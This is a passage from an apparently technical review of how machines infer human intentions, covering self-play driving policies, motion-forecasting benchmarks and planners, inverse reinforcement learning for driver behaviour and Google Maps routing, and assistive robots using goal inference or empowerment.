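Model-free robots have also done poorly in some later tests. *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026) trained robots at a road junction and then tested them on a motorway merge without retraining. A pure PPO robot failed completely. Two methods that included a planner succeeded in 83% and 88% of the hardest merges, although only one had a learned component. *HyPlan* (2025) reports that a pure reinforcement learner drove fastest in its simulations but gave up safety for speed, while hybrids of planning and learning were safer than either alone.

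In *self-play*, a policy learns by driving among copies of itself, without human data. *SPACeR* (2025) cites a system called GIGAFlow as evidence that large-scale self-play can produce robust driving policies, so the failure in 2019 was not due to a limit of model-free learning itself. However, the copies can settle on conventions that work among themselves but that no human driver would recognise.

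One such habit is relying too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes this in policies trained for the streets of Tartu, Estonia, although they negotiated junctions without collisions. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) likewise found that a PPO policy tends to adapt too closely to the drivers it trained with. To address this, it lets a rule-based planner drive and switches to the learned policy only when none of the planner's options is acceptable.

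Correcting this may take very little human data. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) gave their policy a simple reward for reaching its goal safely and an incentive to stay close to the behaviour in 30 minutes of recorded human driving. Comparable methods that only imitate people need 2,500 times as much data, or about 1,250 hours. After 15 hours of training on one consumer graphics card, the policy coordinated with recorded human drivers it hadn't seen before. Recorded drivers can't react to a robot, though, so this doesn't show how people would respond to it.

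Another option is to find a better substitute for the human driver. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026) had two language models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, drive in a simplified merge and compared their driving with people's. Without any training for the task, both models reproduced important features of how people's driving depended on the cars' positions. The researchers want tests in more complex traffic before anyone relies on such models in place of people.

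## Recorded traffic and route planning in use

In the simulated merges, the researchers knew what the drivers wanted because they had written the reward functions. Nobody knows what the drivers in a recording of real traffic want, but recordings offer far more data, and with enough data black-box predictors should at least match intent-based ones.

### How motion forecasters work

A motion forecaster predicts where the road users around a self-driving car will go next. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published more than 500,000 recorded traffic scenes that researchers use to compare forecasters. *RetroMotion* (2025) describes the task as predicting movement up to eight seconds ahead from the map, the traffic lights and one second of everyone's past movement. A driver approaching a junction could do several things, so forecasters usually give six possible paths, each with a confidence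 score.

The recording shows only the path the driver took. The usual error measures compare it with whichever of the six predicted paths came closest and ignore the others. Suppose a forecaster predicts five paths that go straight on and one, with very low confidence, that turns left. If the driver turns left, the forecaster can still get an almost perfect score. Benchmarks therefore also report mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and takes the confidence scores into account.

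Some forecasting systems start with the driver's intention. The survey *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes IntentNet, a 2018 system whose designers listed manoeuvres such as turning left and changing lanes, and trained a separate predictor for each. DenseTNT starts from many closely spaced places where the car might end up. Motion Transformer (MTR) starts from "intention points", which its designers found by clustering the end points of recorded paths. Other systems generate whole paths without a list of places or manoeuvres.

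In these systems, an intention is little more than where the car will be in eight seconds. Two drivers who are about to turn left have the same intention, even if one is going to a hospital and the other to a cinema. The end point is also the last part of the path that the system has to predict, so the system is making a rough forecast and then a detailed one. It could do both very well without revealing why anyone is making the trip.

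A forecaster that starts from end points depends on having the right one on its list, and the assistive arm's list didn't include the napkin. *Recall to Predict* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by choosing complete, physically possible movements from a stored bank. When forecasters generate paths directly, training usually corrects only the path closest to the recording, so the six paths can end up nearly identical. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making each path depend on the ones before it. In training, the first path that comes close enough to the recorded one counts as correct, which pushes later paths to cover other possibilities.

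### Intention stages when data are plentiful

Zhou and colleagues' system, which has no list of goals, won Waymo's 2025 challenge for forecasting several interacting road users together. Its closest forecast ended 1.69 metres from the true position on average, compared with 2.27 metres for *IMPACT* (2025), which explicitly predicts behavioural intentions. Zhou and colleagues' system also had a higher mean average precision (mAP), at 0.295 against 0.266. IMPACT's intention labels may not add much information, because 89% of cases fall into one category, "Ignored". IMPACT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.98 on that category, but labelling every case "Ignored" would score 0.94.

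On Argoverse 2, another public dataset, the average error at the end of the path was 1.26 metres for Zhou and colleagues' model and 1.44 metres for MTR with its intention points. But the part of their model that processes the scene came from QCNet, an earlier forecaster that already scored 1.29 metres, so most of the advantage over MTR may be unrelated to intentions. On Waymo's benchmark for single road users, a version of MTR that also used laser scans had a slightly higher mAP than their model but larger errors.

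An intention stage can still improve a particular system. *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) reports that MTR's clustered intention points worked better than evenly spaced ones, although this comparison does not include a system without an intention stage. In *Foresight in Motion*, Pei, Shi and colleagues (2025) divide the scene into a grid and use maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward for each square. They then sample many routes across the grid and give these to a neural network as hints about where the driver may go. They report more confident forecasts and results competitive with the best on two public datasets.

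With plenty of data, a forecaster can lead a benchmark without an explicit intention stage, but there is no good evidence that such a stage does harm. The two designs may also differ less than they seem to. *RetroMotion* found that ordinary training on recorded movements produced a forecaster that could follow instructions about goals, so a network may learn something about goals even without a component designed to represent them.

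### Forecasting error and driving quality

Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, note that only 8 centimetres separate the top 20 forecasters on Waymo's leaderboard. They tested whether better forecasts make a car drive better, using 50 recorded scenes in which the car had to deal with other road users, such as at a merge or a pedestrian crossing. A simulated car drove through each scene while everyone else moved exactly as they had in the recording.

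The researchers combined each forecaster with two planners. The simple planner considers only the likeliest path for each road user. The contingency planner prepares for several possible paths and puts off choosing between its plans until the situation becomes clearer. Scores run from 0 to 1 and reward safety, progress and comfort, and a collision that is the car's fault reduces the score for that scene to 0. "Mini" marks a smaller version of a forecaster:

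| Forecaster | Error on recorded data (metres) | Score, simple planner | Score, contingency planner | Collisions in 50 scenes (simple / contingency) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecasts | 0 | 0.746 | 0.881 | 6 / 1 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 | 0.654 | 0.837 | 7 / 3 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.53 | 0.693 | 0.836 | 5 / 2 |
| MTR | 0.60 | 0.697 | 0.818 | 6 / 4 |
| AutoBot | 0.60 | 0.585 | 0.790 | 7 / 4 |
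| MTR-Mini | 0.64 | 0.697 | 0.850 | 8 / 1 |
| AutoBot-Mini | 1.20 | 0.580 | 0.805 | 7 / 2 |
| Simple physics, such as constant speed | 2.23 to 3.89 | 0.697 | 0.748 | 9 / 2 |

Of the learned forecasters, MTR-Mini gave the contingency planner its best driving score, although four of the other five had lower forecasting errors. We shouldn't give that ranking much weight, because a single collision can change a score by up to 0.02. The effect of the planner is much clearer, since the simple planner with perfect forecasts scored slightly lower than the contingency planner with simple physics forecasts.

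The simple planner uses only the most likely of the six predicted paths, so an error measure based on the best of the six is a poor guide to the accuracy of the forecast it uses. If the most likely path for another car switches between turning and going straight several times a second, the planner also keeps revising its plan and the ride becomes jerky. AutoBot's forecasts were among the least stable, and Bouzidi and colleagues think this is why it did so badly with the simple planner.

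*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes another problem with recorded data. A car that uses a different forecaster will move differently, so other drivers will react differently, and the forecaster will face situations that the recordings don't contain. The researchers ran eight forecasters in a traffic simulator with real street maps. A forecaster's average error on a fixed set of recordings from the simulator wasn't a reliable guide to how well the car drove. Measuring the error while the car was driving gave a much better guide, removing 77% of the mismatch between error and driving performance with one planner and 70% with another.

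The forecaster's speed also mattered. When the more sophisticated planner had to work in real time, the car scored 0.753 with a forecaster that assumed constant speed and 0.616 with HiVT, a neural network that took 24 times as long to produce a forecast. When the planner had 30 times as long, the scores were almost equal, at 0.761 and 0.753. Unlike Bouzidi and colleagues, Tran and colleagues found that stable forecasts made little difference, perhaps because the two studies used different planners.

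Distelzweig and colleagues also ran their routine tests with the other cars replaying recorded movements. A rule-based planner scored 41.1 out of 100 with no forecasts, 92.8 when it assumed that everyone would keep a constant velocity, and 93.8 with perfect forecasts. The constant-velocity assumption therefore provided nearly all of the benefit of perfect forecasts.

One study that appears to disagree, *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022), found that replacing a simple physical model with a learned forecaster clearly improved planning. But it mainly measured how closely the plan matched what the human driver had done, and a car can match a human's path well and still drive badly. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) found that improving the match to the human's path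 often made the driving worse, and vice versa. In Distelzweig and colleagues' tests, the learned planner GameFormer scored 76 for matching the human's path but 35 for driving, while the rule-based planner scored 43 for matching and 92 for driving.

### Estimating how considerate a driver is

Where two cars compete for the same gap, it may help to know how much each driver cares about the other. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, estimated this from the way people drove. They used a measure from psychology called *social value orientation*, which expresses the balance between a person's own reward and someone else's as an angle $\varphi$:

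$$g_1 = \cos(\varphi)\, r_1 + \sin(\varphi)\, r_2$$

Here $r_1$ is the first driver's reward, $r_2$ is the other driver's, and $g_1$ is what the first driver tries to maximise. At 0° drivers care only about themselves, at 45° they weigh both rewards equally, and at 90° they care only about the other driver. At −45° they are competitive and want to do better than the other driver.

Suppose a driver who lets another car in loses 1 unit and the other driver gains 3. A selfish driver counts only the loss and doesn't yield. For a driver at 45°, who weights both outcomes equally, yielding is worth 0.71 × (−1) + 0.71 × 3 ≈ 1.41, so that driver yields. The decision changes at about 18°, where the two terms cancel.

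Schwarting and colleagues learned the rewards from recordings of US Highway 101 by inverse reinforcement learning. For each possible angle, they calculated how a driver would move if all the drivers responded to each other in the way that was best for them. The angle whose path came closest to the real one was the likeliest, and they kept updating the estimate during the merge. They tested the forecasts on 92 merges:

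| Assumption about the drivers | Squared error, relative to the first row |
|---|---|
| Each treats the others as moving obstacles | 1.00 |
| They respond to each other, and all are selfish | 0.95 |
| They respond to each other, with the best fixed angle | 0.82 |
| They respond to each other, with an angle estimated as they drive | 0.75 |

The paper's main result is a 25% reduction in squared error, which means the typical distance between forecast and reality fell by only about 13%. About a fifth of the reduction in squared error came from modelling how drivers respond to each other, and the rest came from the angle.

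The best results came from letting the angle change. In one merge, the driver already in the lane first looked selfish, then considerate while dropping back to open a gap, then selfish again after closing it a few seconds later. Letting the angle change helps the forecast follow events, but it makes the angle look more like a description of what the driver is doing than a lasting preference. The 92 merges provide little evidence of whether a driver who is considerate at one merge will be considerate at the next. The researchers also demonstrated left turns across oncoming traffic, but only in simulation, with drivers whose angles they had chosen.

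Later papers have adopted and criticised the measure. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) uses social value orientation as a hidden property of each driver and extends it to all nearby vehicles. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) accepts that the measure helps to explain how people drive, but objects that some rewards, such as avoiding a collision, are shared by both drivers.

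The estimated angle also depends on which rewards the designers include. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* considers two cars that would pass a merge point 0.2 metres apart if they kept their speeds. A driver who only maximised utility would carry on, unless the designers had added a reward for keeping a distance. At three places in the Netherlands, real drivers merging at low speeds left average headways (the gap plus the length of the car in front) of 12.6 to 36.1 metres. In a model without a reward for distance, such headways might wrongly count as concern for the other driver.

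### Route preferences in Google Maps

Google has used inverse reinforcement learning on a much larger scale to recommend routes. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2024) inferred a reward function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips. Rawat and Rust call it the largest published application of the method.

Inferring rewards has a practical advantage even if the only aim is to predict routes. A policy would need a separate set of turns for every destination, on a network of about 200 million road segments. Google can instead store one reward per segment and use the same rewards in an ordinary route search to find the best path to any destination.

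Barnes and colleagues report that their method improved route quality by 16% to 24%. They measure quality, which they also call accuracy, as the share of trips on which the recommended route exactly matched the one the person took. For cars worldwide, this share rose from 42.8% with Google's hand-tuned penalties to 49.6%, a relative increase of 16%. The average overlap between the two routes rose less, from 69% to 72%. The 24% improvement was for mopeds and other two-wheelers, for which the researchers had data only from a smaller region.

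These figures therefore measure how well the system predicts people's routes, not whether people liked the new routes better, arrived sooner or felt safer. The trips also came from people navigating with Google Maps. Many were presumably following a route it had suggested, so the new system was partly learning to predict the old system's advice.

The researchers also compared different kinds of reward function in nine cities. These are the results for cars, all but the first two with their own learning method:

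| What the reward function contains | Routes matched exactly |
|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3% |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Learned weights on road features | 45.5% |
| A neural network that combines road features | 46.3% |
| A separate adjustment for each road segment | 49.3% |
| The network and the separate adjustments | 50.3% |

The weights and the network describe general tastes, such as how much people dislike poor surfaces. Nearly all of the 360 million parameters are adjustments for individual stretches of road, and these adjustments account for about half of the total improvement. They are much closer to a record of where people drive than to a description of their tastes, and they would not help on a newly opened road.

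In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers kept using the road, so the system gave that segment a higher reward and stopped sending people on a long detour. The higher reward usefully corrected for the map error, but it isn't evidence that drivers prefer gated roads. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rewards won't reflect what users prefer, because some of the recorded routes were poor choices.

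The method assumes that people weigh alternatives for the next ten road segments and follow the best path after that. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may really plan this way, but the method was only slightly more accurate than maximum-entropy learning, at 50.3% against 50.1%. The main reason to prefer it is that it trained 70% faster.

### The driver who speeds

Suppose someone regularly drives at 80 miles an hour where the limit is 70. A forecaster should predict 80, and inverse reinforcement learning would probably infer that the driver values speed more than obeying the limit. But the driver may be keeping up with traffic, running late or failing to notice the signs. More recordings could help distinguish some of these explanations. For example, someone who speeds only when surrounded by faster cars is probably keeping up with them.

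Even the right explanation wouldn't settle how fast this person would want a self-driving car to go. A driver who hurries because driving is boring may be happy to travel at 70 if they can read a book. Another who speeds because they trust their own reactions may not want a machine to take the same risk. Recordings of people driving themselves don't show what speed they would want as passengers, but the car's designers could ask them, or let them choose the car's speed and see whether they keep to that choice after a few weeks.

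## Assistive robots that infer goals, and robots that help without inferring them

An assistive arm that fetches the wrong object has failed, even if it predicted its user's every movement. Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, prefer to infer the goal from the commands the user already gives, because they worry that having to tell the robot what to fetch would add to the user's mental effort.

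### Helping in proportion to confidence

In Jain and Argall's system, a user steers an arm with a joystick while the software repeats three steps:

1. Update the probability of each object by Bayes' rule. An object becomes likelier if the hand is near it, or if the user's command resembles the one the software would choose to reach it.
2. Measure confidence $C$ as the probability of the likeliest object minus that of the next likeliest.
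3. Mix the user's command $u_H$ with the software's own command $u_R$ for the likeliest object:

$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_H + \alpha\,u_R$$

The software's share $\alpha$ is 0 until $C$ passes 0.3. It then rises to 0.7 at $C = 0.9$ and stays there, so the user always keeps at least 30% of the control. (The published formula for the rising part would give the software 105% of the control at $C = 0.9$. It presumably should subtract 0.3 from $C$ first.)

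Take the person choosing between the cup on the left and the phone on the right. If their pushes on the joystick are as informative as their hand movements were, the software's share rises quickly:

| Pushes so far | Probability of the cup | Confidence | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| One left | 0.73 | 0.45 | 18% |
| Two left | 0.88 | 0.75 | 53% |
| Three left | 0.95 | 0.90 | 70% |

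The table assumes that the goal stays the same. Jain and Argall's software also includes a 10% chance at each step that the user has changed their mind. If it had rated the cup 99.9% likely, it would need only two pushes to the right before it rated the phone more likely, instead of the six it would need without that 10% chance.

Jain and Argall tested the system with 12 able-bodied people who had never operated a robotic arm. They report that it inferred goals better than two earlier methods, one of which used only the hand's distance from each object.

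### Acting on every possible goal

A robot that waits until it is confident may wait too long. If the cup and the phone stand side by side at the far end of the table, the user's commands are much the same for both until the hand is nearly there. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, pointed out that the robot could still help by moving towards both. Their method chooses the movement with the lowest expected cost:

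$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_g P(g)\, C_g(s,a)$$

$C_g(s,a)$ is the total remaining cost if the robot makes movement $a$ now and the goal turns out to be $g$.

Let the two objects be 2 units apart and 10 units ahead of the hand, and let the cost be the distance left to travel. If both are equally likely, the options for the next 5 units of movement are:

| Movement | Left if the cup is the goal | Left if the phone is the goal | Expected |
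|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10.05 | 10.05 | 10.05 |
| Straight ahead | 5.10 | 5.10 | 5.10 |
| Towards the phone | 5.24 | 5.05 | 5.15 |

Jain and Argall's software would give no help here because its confidence is 0. Javdani and colleagues' method would cover about half the distance without inferring the goal. It can't do this if the objects are on opposite sides of the hand, because any movement towards one is then away from the other.

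To find the best plan exactly, the robot would have to consider everything it might later learn about the goal, which takes too much computation. *Hindsight optimisation* avoids this by assuming that the goal will become known right after the next movement. The robot therefore never moves just to learn about the goal, but the user's commands keep supplying evidence. The method also assumes that people steer as if they had no assistance. Hoffman and colleagues warn in their review that people quickly adapt to what a robot does, so its inferences about them soon go out of date.

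Javdani and colleagues report three studies, in which 10 people grasped objects with a remote-controlled arm, 23 used an arm in a feeding task, and 28 wrapped gifts alongside a robot. People reached their goals faster and with less input using their method than with robots that identified the goal before helping. In the gift-wrapping study, people also spent less time idle and collided with the robot less often.

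*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) found, however, that users gave the assistance mixed ratings and described a trade-off between keeping control and finishing quickly. The robot could be right about which object someone wanted and still move the arm in a way that person disliked. Its cost function covered reaching the object, but some users also cared about steering the arm themselves.

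### Users with a wrong idea of the controls

Both methods interpret commands by assuming that the user knows roughly what the commands do. Suppose a user thinks a full push of the joystick moves the arm 2 centimetres, but it moves the arm 5. To reach a cup 4 centimetres away, they push twice, and the arm travels 10 centimetres and knocks the cup over. Software that assumed the user understood the joystick would infer that they wanted something 10 centimetres away.

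Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You’re Going?*, proposed that many apparent errors are sensible actions based on a wrong idea of how a system moves. Their method first learns that idea from tasks in which the goal is known. Write $T(s' \mid s,a)$ for the probability, in the user's mind, that action $a$ leads from situation $s$ to situation $s'$. For any candidate $T$, the method can work out the value of each action as the user would see it:

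$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

The softmax formula turns these values into probabilities of actions, and the method searches for the $T$ that makes the user's recorded actions most probable. This reverses the usual inverse reinforcement learning problem, since the rewards $R$ are known and the method infers the user's beliefs. Recordings of where the arm went can't supply $T$ directly, because the user may have expected the arm to go somewhere else.

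Many beliefs can explain the same actions. If every recording shows the user reaching for the cup, the user may think that every push of the joystick leads to the cup. Reddy and colleagues used two remedies. One is to record tasks with several goals, because a user who thought that everything led to the cup wouldn't steer differently when they wanted the phone. The other is to assume that the user expects only results that some available command could produce, so that their mistake is mixing up the commands.

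Once the method has learned $T$, it can correct the user's commands. It works out where the user expects command $a_H$ to take them, then carries out the command whose real result is most similar:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a D_{KL}\big(T(\cdot \mid s, a_H)\ \|\ T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s, a)\big)$$

Here the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ compares the expected results with the real ones. For the user with the joystick, the software would replace each full push with a gentler one that moved the arm 2 centimetres. It wouldn't need any information about the cup, because it infers only where the user wants the arm to be a moment later.

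Twelve people tried this in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Without help, they played as if they underestimated gravity, and they often crashed. The method found that their actions made more sense for a slower version of the game. With its corrections, they landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less. They also rated these statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

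| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |

All the differences except the first were statistically significant. The players apparently didn't mind that the software changed their commands, perhaps because the spacecraft now did what they intended.

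Nobody could check the players' real beliefs, so Reddy and colleagues took the better landings as evidence that the method had learned those beliefs accurately. But the spacecraft also flew 30% slower with help, and a slower spacecraft may be easier to land whatever the player believes. The study did not compare the method with an assistant that only slowed the spacecraft down.

The evidence that the method improves reward inference comes from a simulated person with known false beliefs. Maximum causal entropy learning failed to recover that person's rewards under the assumption that they understood their surroundings, but succeeded with the beliefs the method had learned. Learning the beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. The researchers connect this to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, since the known goals in the first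 stage supply information that behaviour alone could not.

### Goals from camera images

Robots that infer a goal usually need a list of objects and their locations. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) replaced the list with a camera on the robot's hand. In a study with 18 people, the camera worked about as well as a perfect list, and it took less time and effort than the alternatives when the list was incomplete or wrong.

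A camera can find the objects, but the robot also has to work out what someone might want to do with them. *Casper* (2025) interprets short stretches of a user's steering with a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text. Such a model contains a good deal of common-sense knowledge, such as that someone moving a mug towards a coffee machine probably wants coffee. *I See What You Want* (2026) also works from a visual history of the steering, and infers intent at more than one level. These systems make the list of possible goals much longer and more flexible, but they still have to infer which goal is the right one.

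### Increasing what a person can do

*AvE* proposed helping people without inferring their goals. In its opening example, a robot operates four doors, and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that infers goals mistakes the goal for B and opens only that door. The proposed robot instead opens whichever doors give the person more places to go. Door A is too small for the person and door D leads to the same place as C, so the robot opens B and C.

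*Empowerment* puts a number on this idea. According to *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), Klyubin and colleagues introduced it as a motive for artificial agents with no task of their own. Salge and Polani later proposed that robots keep people's empowerment high, as part of a replacement for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The definition is

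$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A)} I(A; S_T \mid s), \qquad I(A; S_T \mid s) = H(S_T \mid s) - H(S_T \mid A, s)$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of $T$ actions and $S_T$ is the situation at the end. $H$ is entropy, so $I$, the *mutual information*, is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose their actions, whether or not they actually would.

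If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the person can reach. With only door C open, the person can stay or go through, so there are two outcomes and empowerment is 1 bit. Opening B as well makes three outcomes, or 1.58 bits, and opening A and D adds nothing.

Chance reduces empowerment. Suppose a user can push a joystick to move a robot arm left or right. If the arm always moves the way they push, they have 1 bit of empowerment. If it moves the wrong way 10% of the time, they have 0.53 bits. If it moves the wrong way half the time, they have none, because the arm still ends up in two different places but their push doesn't affect which.

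*AvE* compared empowerment with goal inference in a simulation. A person stood on a grid with heavy blocks on all four sides and wanted to get to some other square. A robot could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. These are the results over 100 randomly placed goals:

| Robot | Person reached the goal | Average steps when they did |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
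| Infers the goal from all squares | 50% | 2.3 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.9 |

Goal inference did better with a short, correct list of possible goals, but otherwise it failed about half the time. When the person started in a corner, it succeeded at least 90% of the time, even with a poor list. It failed when the robot put a block on top of the goal. The simulated person then waited next to the block, so the robot learned nothing more, much like the simulated car that never found out whether drivers would let it merge. A human model that treated the waiting as evidence might have solved this. Empowerment avoided the problem because moving the block away gave the person more places to go.

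The researchers then tested the idea with 20 people playing Lunar Lander. Calculating empowerment was too slow for a live game, so they simulated ten random flights from each position and measured how much the end points varied. This measure is a rough substitute because it includes variation that the player doesn't control. Each participant played 50 games with a software copilot that earned a bonus for a higher score on this measure and 50 with one that didn't. The players landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it.

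This is a clear improvement, but both copilots had access to the player's last 20 commands and earned a reward in training for landing in the right place, so they could learn to infer the goal from the commands without an explicit list of goals. The study shows that empowerment can make such a copilot more useful, but it doesn't show that empowerment alone is enough. When the researchers set the weight on the empowerment bonus too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, because a spacecraft that has landed can't go anywhere else.

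### The influence a person already has

Counting end points becomes harder as the surroundings become more complex. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* instead uses *effective empowerment*, which measures how much influence people have when they act as they normally do:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

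$\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the person and the robot, $a^H_t$ is the person's action at time $t$, and $s^+$ is a situation a random number of steps later.

To estimate this, the method trains two predictors of the future, one that receives the person's latest action as input and one that doesn't. The robot gets a reward when the predictor with the action gives a higher probability than the other to what happens next. Suppose a cook ends up at the stove 50% of the time overall, but 80% of the time after stepping left. When the cook steps left and later reaches the stove, the robot's reward is $\ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47$. If a crate blocked the way and the step made no difference, the reward would be 0, so the robot learns to move the crate.

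The researchers tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two players share a kitchen. A network trained to imitate people played the cook, and these were the average scores with different assistants:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | AvE's measure | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
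| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment did best in every kitchen. In the ring-shaped kitchen, its assistant learned to wait until the cook had put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot. But the assistant that inferred rewards was a weak baseline, since it did much worse than a random one in the cramped room. A comparison with a robot that had a short, correct list of goals would have been a harder test, because *AvE* found that inference worked better in that case.

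### The theorem linking empowerment to reward

A robot could increase someone's influence without helping them get what they want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives conditions under which the two go together:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad J \ge \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$$

$J$ is the person's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $e$ is about 2.72. With $\beta = 5$, an effective empowerment of 0.25 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.27, and an effective empowerment of 1 guarantees at least 0.54. The theorem makes four assumptions:

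- The person makes softmax choices with reliability $\beta$.
- Their reward function is equally likely to be any of those on a certain scale, so no situation is more likely than another to be the one they want.
- Every situation is reachable in the long run.
- The discount factor $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, which means that the robot looks far ahead.

The proof has three steps:

1. Over a long enough horizon, where someone ends up depends on what they want. So their actions can't reveal more about where they will end up than about their reward function.
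2. A softmax chooser's actions reveal much about the reward function only if some actions are clearly better than others for them. If all actions were equally good, they would choose at random.
3. Since expected rewards can't be negative on this scale, large differences between actions are possible only if the better actions earn a lot.

The first step is surprising for a method that doesn't infer rewards. It means that, under these assumptions, a person can have high effective empowerment only if their actions carry a lot of information about what they want. An observer who knew how the person chose their actions could then infer a good deal about their rewards, but the robot in this method doesn't use that information.

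The second step is why a larger $\beta$ weakens the guarantee. Very reliable choosers act differently even when the options differ only slightly in value, so their actions can reveal a lot about what they want without bringing them much value.

The theorem gives only a lower limit on reward, and the actual reward could fall while that limit rises. The limit also applies to the average over all the reward functions someone might have, so it does not guarantee anything for a person with one particular goal.

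### How much prediction these methods need

A robot that doesn't infer goals can still use a model of the person. The robot in *AvE*'s grid needs the least, since it only has to know which moves are open to the person, not which one they will choose. Effective empowerment needs more, because the robot has to observe the person's actions and learn what tends to follow from them. The predictor that doesn't know the latest action also has to average over what the person usually does. The softmax model appears only in the theorem.

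*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) relies explicitly on prediction. Its assistant helps people write code by filling in whatever they are almost certain to write next. A language model estimates the probability of each successive word or symbol, and the assistant learns to offer the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. If the next four symbols have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.60 and the threshold is 0.9, the assistant writes the first three, whose combined probability is 0.94, and leaves the fourth to the programmer.

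The reasoning is that people have little influence over the outcome when what they will type is easy to predict, so their time is better spent on decisions that affect it more. This assistant doesn't explicitly infer what the program is for. But a language model that predicts code well has probably learned something about what programmers are trying to do, so it may be inferring goals implicitly.

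*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) still assumes that the machine has a model of how people would behave under each goal they might have. The machine doesn't try to infer which goal they actually have, because people's goals change and their behaviour may not be enough to identify them. In terms of Bayes' rule, it uses the probability of an action given a goal but never calculates the probability of a goal given an action. An error in this model could still lead to bad help, since the machine would miscalculate what people were able to achieve.

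### Wanting one thing rather than more options

Some people want a particular outcome and have no use for alternatives. Suppose a robot can bring either a tray holding a phone or a tray holding a cup, a napkin and a pen. The person can take one item or nothing, so the phone tray offers two outcomes (1 bit) and the other offers four (2 bits). A robot that maximises empowerment brings the tray with more options, even if the person has been reaching for the phone.

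*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* singles out measures that stay the same when someone changes which outcome serves which goal. Empowerment is one such measure, so the first tray would still be worth 1 bit if we replaced the phone on it with a stapler.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* raises the same objection with a more serious example. Having a child leaves a family with fewer options for holidays, but nobody wants an assistant that stops people from having children. One reply is that effective empowerment is based on people's actual behaviour, so it favours places they tend to go over others they could reach. This helps in the kitchen, where a cook does many different things.

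Effective empowerment helps less with someone who is set on one thing. The mutual information between actions and outcomes can't be larger than the uncertainty about the actions. If a person always takes the phone when they can and ignores the other tray, their actions are certain and their effective empowerment is 0 with either tray. The measure therefore gives the robot no reason to bring the phone, even though this person's wishes are the easiest to predict.

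A more practical reply is to combine the approaches. *AvE* accepts that inference is better when a robot can identify the goal accurately, and suggests empowerment for cases where it can't or where acting on a wrong goal would be risky. A robot could bring the phone if it was 95% sure the person wanted it, and otherwise clear the table so that the person could reach everything. Its confidence would still have to be well founded, which depends on its model of the person.

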